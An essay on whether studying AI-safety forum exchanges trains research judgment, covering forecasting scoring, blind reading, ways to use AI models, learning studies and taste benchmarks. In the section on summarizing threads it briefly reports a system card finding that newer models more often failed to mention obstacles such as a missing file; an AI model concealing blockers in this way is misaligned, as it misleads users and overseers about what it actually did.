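*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Even with 100 questions, a worse forecaster can win by luck. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always 10 percentage points off. In his example, where the events are close to coin tosses, the worse forecaster has a 16 percent chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2 percent chance over 400.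 MacKay once won his department's World Cup forecasting tournament, which covered 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002, and he concludes that he probably got lucky.

Simulations have produced similar results. In *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus added random errors to a perfect forecaster's probabilities. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24 percent of 50-question contests. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

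At four forecasts per exchange, 100 forecasts take 25 exchanges and roughly 70 hours. Getting the equivalent of 100 independent forecasts takes more exchanges, because forecasts about the same exchange tend to be right or wrong together. Someone who is too hopeful about SAEs will probably get several questions about an SAE post wrong, so ten forecasts on one post are worth much less than ten forecasts on ten posts.

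Calibration takes just as long to measure. Suppose 20 of the 100 forecasts were made at 70 percent. A perfectly calibrated reader would expect 14 to come true, but anything from 12 to 16 would be unremarkable. For the first year or so, the scores are mainly useful for finding individual surprises.

People who practise in a group don't have to wait for every outcome. They can score each forecast against the group's average, since individual errors tend to cancel out. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, this method has proved almost as good for evaluating forecasters as scoring them against real results. I would trust it less for a small group of friends who all read the same forum, because they may make similar errors, which wouldn't cancel out.

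### How practice goes wrong

Knowing the outcome ruins the forecasts, and readers are most likely to know it for famous exchanges. Someone who already knows how the SAE dispute went, for example, will find it hard to believe that they would ever have given SAE probes a 70 percent chance. Readers who know or half remember the outcome can still write out the premises and draft a reply, but they should leave the forecasts out of their record.

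Karma and famous names are hard to ignore, but GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, can hide both. It labels the people on a page with letters, so a reader can still follow who is answering whom. The comments also need to be sorted by time, or their order will reveal the votes. *Modesty and diversity* proposes doing all the reading, voting and commenting blind, then revealing the names and forming an overall view. This order is sensible because a specialist's opinion is evidence that a reader shouldn't discard. It also provides a test for deference, since a reader whose view always moves towards the best-known person's after the names appear is probably deferring more than they realize.

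Counting the objections still marked "dropped" on each side is a better way to judge who won than checking who wrote last. In the discussion of the training penalty, the critic wrote the last message, expressing doubt about interpretability scores, and none of the authors replied. But they had already written in the post that they hadn't tested the penalty much on practical tasks, so the two sides hardly disagreed.

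The most tempting shortcut, having an AI model summarize the thread, deprives the reader of practice in sorting the objections and usually reveals the outcome in the first line, even when the summary is accurate. Errors in the summary can also be hard to notice, because a model may receive a page with half the comments missing and summarize the rest as if they were the whole thread. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, in a section on "blocker deception", that in two of the company's tests its newest models failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Asking the model to quote the first and last comments and count the ones in between catches most of these cases.

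The reader shouldn't ask a model who was right, either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. The gap may exaggerate the models' weakness. A commenter estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model couldn't search the web. Still, 60 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and a reader who adopts the model's verdict gets no practice in judging the exchange.

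### Better uses of an AI model

A model is most useful for withholding the comments until the reader asks for them. The reader can give it the whole page and ask for the opening post without the title, summary or later edits, then for the comments one at a time, oldest first, with letters in place of names. If the model also writes the forecasting questions, the reader should ask for a mixture of things that happened and things that didn't, because people learn to answer "yes" when every question describes a real event. Afterwards, it's worth comparing the model's version with the original page.

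The reader can also use a model to find weaknesses in their draft. For example, they can ask for the two strongest replies the author could make to their objection, and the premise each reply defends. *My research process* recommends asking a model for other explanations of a result, because this takes almost no effort and can work. To test their statement of each side's position, the reader can ask the model to quote any sentences in which the person who holds that position contradicts the statement, then check the quotes.

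A model's forecasts are less useful for comparison, since it may have read the exchange during training. The same worry came up in the comments on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, about a test where most of the models had knowledge cutoffs later than the papers. One participant was pretty sure that no model had memorized them. The risk is higher with a much-quoted forum post, so exchanges that began after the model's cutoff are the safest for this purpose.

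Practising with another person also helps. Baig and colleagues had researchers score proposals alone, discuss them in pairs and then revise their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose from 53 percent to 68 percent when the team counted only the revised judgments that people felt strongly confident about. Some of the original disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal. Two people who compare their lists of premises before opening the comments should catch the same kind of mistake.

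A reader who decides to post the reply should write it themselves. LessWrong says its rule for first-time users is close to a complete ban on machine-written text. For longer posts, the site's editor lets an author give an AI model comment-only access to a draft. The model can then leave remarks and suggest changes in the margin, and the author accepts or rejects each suggestion.

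## Does reading exchanges improve research judgment?

No published study seems to have tested this directly by assigning some people to read exchanges and others to do something else, then comparing their judgment. LessWrong lists about 30 posts under research taste, and none has a title that suggests such a test. The case for practising on exchanges therefore rests on studies of similar activities and on what experienced researchers believe taught them judgment.

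### Watching other people learn

People can learn a lot by watching a tutor teach someone else. *Observing Tutorial Dialogues Collaboratively* (Chi, Roy and Hausmann, 2008) compared five ways of teaching 70 students to solve physics problems. Ten students had a tutor to themselves. Others watched a video of the tutoring, alone or with a partner, and the rest studied without the video, again alone or with a partner. The pairs who watched the video learned about as much as the tutored students, and more than those who watched alone, probably because having a partner made them explain and question what they saw.

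Reading a forum exchange is like watching the physics tutoring video, in that one person tries to correct another. Readers who write down an objection before reading the replies may also get some of the benefit of working with a partner. But both sides of a forum dispute may be wrong, whereas a physics tutor knows the right answer.

Studies of worked examples, which show a student every step of a solution, raise the same problem. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri et al., 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 68th percentile. Correct examples worked better than incorrect ones or a mixture of the two. An exchange usually mixes correct and incorrect arguments, and nobody has marked which are correct.

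Schworm and Renkl (2007) studied something closer to forum reading in *Learning Argumentation Skills Through the Use of Prompts for Self-Explaining Examples*, where they showed student teachers videos of people arguing. Watching was enough to teach the students facts about argumentation, but they got better at arguing only if they also answered questions about the principles the speakers were using. This result supports the habit of writing out premises and marking objections, but skill in argument may not carry over to choosing good research.

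### Practice at criticizing papers

At a journal club, people meet to discuss a published paper, much as commenters discuss a post. Linzer, Brown and colleagues (1988) randomly assigned 44 medical interns to a journal club or seminars. In the journal club group, 86 percent said their reading habits had improved, compared with none in the seminar group. The journal club group also gained more knowledge, but they were no better at criticizing a test article. Someone who spends a year reading exchanges may similarly feel much more capable, and know more, without judging new work any better.

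Training peer reviewers has had a measurable but short-lived effect. In *Effects of Training on Quality of Peer Review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers for a medical journal to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training, then sent them all papers with nine major errors planted in them. Soon after the training, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 errors, the self-teaching group 3.14 and the untrained group 2.13. The trained groups had lost their advantage six months later.

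Finding planted errors is much like looking for the weakest premise in a post. The fading suggests that people need to keep practising, which is easier with a steady supply of new exchanges than with a one-day course. It also means that a test on the last day of training would probably overstate the benefit.

### Training in forecasting

The most encouraging evidence comes from forecasting. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed four years of tournaments in which volunteers forecast world events. Volunteers randomly assigned to receive less than an hour of training in how to think about probabilities had Brier scores 6 to 11 percent better than untrained volunteers. An improvement of that size would lower a reader's mean score from 0.235 to between 0.21 and 0.22.

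The trained volunteers learned general habits, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. These habits should also help with forecasts about an exchange. But the volunteers learned them from a short lesson and used them to forecast elections and wars, so the study doesn't show that reading old disputes adds anything. A student could get the proven part of the benefit from a similar lesson in an afternoon.

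Language models offer some evidence that a record of past results can teach research judgment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing research ideas and their experimental results from published papers. They trained a model on 6,000 pairs and gave it access to related papers. On new pairs about language processing, the model picked the better idea 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.9 percent for human experts. The human figure shows that experience can be of little help with a narrow question like this. But a person who studies 25 exchanges a year would need 240 years to see 6,000, so people would have to learn much more from each one than the model did.

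### What researchers say taught them

Neel Nanda thinks research taste is mostly learned, though talent helps. He defines it to include choosing a problem, noticing which odd results deserve attention, designing an experiment that separates two explanations, and knowing when to give up. He compares learning it to training a neural network, which needs many varied examples with feedback. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but can wait months or years to find out whether a project was worth starting. People therefore tend to learn to design experiments much sooner than they learn to choose projects.

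Nanda recommends finding more examples and learning more from each. He thinks a mentor is probably the biggest help, and advises students to predict the mentor's answer before asking a question, then study the cases where their predictions were wrong. He also likes to repeat a mentor's reasoning in his own words and ask what he has missed. He suggests predicting a paper's methods and results before reading them, but warns that published papers are a biased sample and often contain mistakes.

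The exercises in Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* also depend on other people's judgment. He suggests that researchers list research ideas, ask a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss any ratings they still disagree with after some thought. He also recommends interviewing researchers about how they choose problems, and reading the history of science to find out why some people pursued important directions that others ignored.

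Reading exchanges is a fairly good substitute for some of what people learn from testing their own ideas and working with a mentor. Exchanges contain many judgments by experienced people, usually with reasons, and readers can compare the older ones with later results. A reader can go through an exchange in an evening, while testing an idea of their own might take months. Exchanges are most useful for learning to make judgments that take a long time to check, such as whether a line of research will succeed, because readers of older exchanges don't have to wait for the results. Unlike an old thread, however, a mentor can look at a student's own idea and answer questions about it.

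Readers also miss most of what happens in a research project. A reader of the SAE posts learns about the stray question marks in a sentence or two, without puzzling over a suspicious result for two days before thinking to check the punctuation. Olah warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before doing any hands-on research, because taste needs both theoretical knowledge and close familiarity with the work. He suggests helping with someone else's project, which provides that familiarity without a long commitment.

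Exchanges also cannot teach much about problems that nobody wrote about. People rarely post about ideas they dropped after a week, and a promising question that everyone overlooked has no thread. Exchanges train people to judge ideas that somebody else has already found and explained, but critics get little practice at finding ideas, which is a large part of research.

### How hard judgment is to measure

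To test whether reading exchanges helps, researchers would first need a way to score research judgment. The TASTE benchmark shows that this is difficult even when experienced researchers only have to pick the better of two AI safety proposals.

Baig and colleagues had a language model write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience and assigned four to each question. The four scored that question's proposals from 1 to 5 and split into two pairs for the discussions. The team then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair.

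Agreement rose from 53 to 68 percent, but discussion alone doesn't explain the rise, since agreement across all revised preferences was 49 percent. Agreement was clearly above chance only for revised preferences in which the researcher was strongly confident. The team kept only these preferences, required a gap of at least two points between the proposals, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

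The estimate of 77 percent human agreement applies to these 92 pairs, in which one researcher saw a clear difference. It is partly simulated because, for many pairs, no single researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals. The team instead drew a score for each proposal from whoever had scored it and compared the two. Baig and colleagues give a more conventional figure of 83 percent in their blog post, but it covers only the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored directly.

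Agreement can be converted into a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose each pair has a right answer and two judges are each right with probability q, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If agreement is 77 percent, q is about 87 percent, but if agreement is 53 percent, q is only about 62 percent. Errors in the labels also hide some of a student's improvement. A student whose true accuracy rises by 5 points would appear to gain about 3.7 points when scored against labels that are 87 percent accurate, and only about 1.2 against labels that are 62 percent accurate. Researchers with similar training probably make some of the same mistakes, so they may agree more often than they would if their errors were independent.

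In the recorded discussions, 17 percent of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9 percent because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Careful reading practice might reduce both. The largest group, at 23 percent, came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Another 21 percent came from weighing importance, novelty and ease differently. An exchange can reveal these differences, but showing whose expectations were right often takes an experiment, and a difference in weighting may have no right answer.

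Low scores can also have causes other than poor judgment. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent overall but 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. A student with good judgment could also score low by making this mistake.

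Every other model Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range that guessing could easily produce. Someone who guessed on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 percent of attempts, so modest differences between models are weak evidence about which has better judgment.

A commenter on Baig and colleagues' LessWrong post pointed out that the researchers had discussed the proposals while the models had not, which further complicates the comparison with people. One of the post's authors granted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

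On another benchmark, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models outperformed people at designing experiments. Each model worked on fixed research problems and decided which experiments to run, while a separate AI wrote the code. Sherburn scored the results and recorded how much computing the experiments used. The best human expert on each task used about 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same score. The benchmark has only eight tasks and the uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times.

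The two benchmarks tested different models and different abilities. TASTE measures whether a judge agrees with researchers about proposals, while TasteVal measures whether a researcher's choices lead to good results. People who improve at one may not improve at the other, so a claim that reading exchanges "improves research judgment" should specify which ability improves.

### The risks of learning from one community

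Most authors on the two forums know each other's work, and many know each other personally. A newcomer who learns only from them will pick up their vocabulary, and shard theory's vocabulary made related work in other fields harder to find. The newcomer may also pick up their sense of which questions are respectable. Carlsmith suspected that the people around him had influenced his view of scheming, and a less experienced student is unlikely to be more resistant.

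A reader who learns judgment from a community can also learn its mistakes. In early 2024, a reader who copied the prevailing enthusiasm for SAEs would have sounded well informed, but would have learned the mistake that Google DeepMind's team later described. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah tells researchers to ask how their own taste and their community's have been wrong over the last few years. Old exchanges are useful for this if the reader also looks for assumptions that neither side questioned.

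Some ways of measuring judgment reward conformity. The ten researchers behind TASTE came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so a student could raise their score by learning what people in that circle like. Other measures have a similar weakness. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) uses how quickly papers gain citations, which Mahajan and colleagues suspect is a flawed measure. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This method would give no credit for an excellent idea that nobody else had.

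Readers can also easily mistake skill in argument for skill in research, because forums show the first much more clearly. Someone who can find the hidden premise in any post will look impressive in a comment section, even if they have never chosen a project that worked. Nanda warns that people usually become confident in their ideas well before their intuitions are good, and winning arguments could make this worse.

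Too much practice at criticism might do harm. In a comment that Olah quotes, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy says that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that people at first dismissed most of his best work. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored good criticism and failed are less likely to be giving advice. As a precaution, readers could end some practice sessions by proposing an experiment instead of another objection.

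Research ideas can look better on paper than they turn out to be. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work. After the work was done, reviewers' scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, which closed the lead the model's ideas had held as proposals. A reader who practises only on written arguments never gets to correct their judgment of an idea against the results of carrying it out.

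### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would randomly assign newcomers to three groups and give each the same time, say 70 hours. The first would work through exchanges using a routine of premises, forecasts and replies. The second would read the same opening posts and the later results, without the argument. The third would help with small experiments. Comparing the first two groups would show whether newcomers learn anything from the disputes themselves, and comparing them with the third would show what newcomers give up by reading instead of helping with experiments.

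The main outcome should be how accurately participants predict results. They could read the plans for pairs of experiments that other people had finished but not yet published, and predict which method would perform better. This avoids rewarding people for agreeing with a particular group, and some of the experiments should come from outside AI safety for the same reason. If the organizers had to use published work, they could check whether participants already knew a paper by showing them only its title and author list and asking for everything they could recall. Someone in the discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* used this method to test a model for memorization.

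A second outcome could measure skill at judging arguments, to find out whether people improve only at that. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) rated critiques of argumentative positions without looking at who or what had written them. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes the dataset as having 287 positions and 763 critiques, with ratings from 0 to 1 on seven qualities. When a critique is reasonably clear, the scoring method gives half the weight to errors in judging its overall quality. It gives another fifth to errors in judging its centrality multiplied by its strength, because a strong objection to a side issue shouldn't count for much.

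Suppose the expert rates a critique 0.8 overall, 0.9 for centrality and 0.8 for strength, while a student gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplying centrality by strength gives 0.72 for the expert and 0.40 for the student. If the other ratings match, the student's penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.164, where 0 is perfect. The student recognized that the objection was strong but underestimated how central it was to the argument.

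Cooper rated almost all of the critiques this measure would use, sometimes alone, and she and her colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are partly subjective. They also warn that the critiques written by language models are disproportionately weak, so a participant might score well just by recognizing machine-written prose. Using only human critiques would prevent this.

The test would also need enough participants to detect a benefit. Suppose each participant judges 50 pairs of experiments, and true accuracy varies between participants with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Luck on 50 questions has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the combined standard deviation is about 8.7 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point benefit at the 5 percent significance level, the organizers would need about 47 people in each group. For a 2-point benefit, they would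 need almost 300 in each group.

Everyone should take the tests before the training, just after it and again six months later, since the peer reviewers' gains had disappeared by then. The organizers should publish their predictions and analysis plan in advance, and the scorers shouldn't know who was in which group. A year or two later, independent researchers could also compare the projects participants chose for themselves. This measure would be noisy, because success depends on luck, money and supervisors as well as judgment, but it is the only one of the three that tests whether people got better at finding something worth working on.
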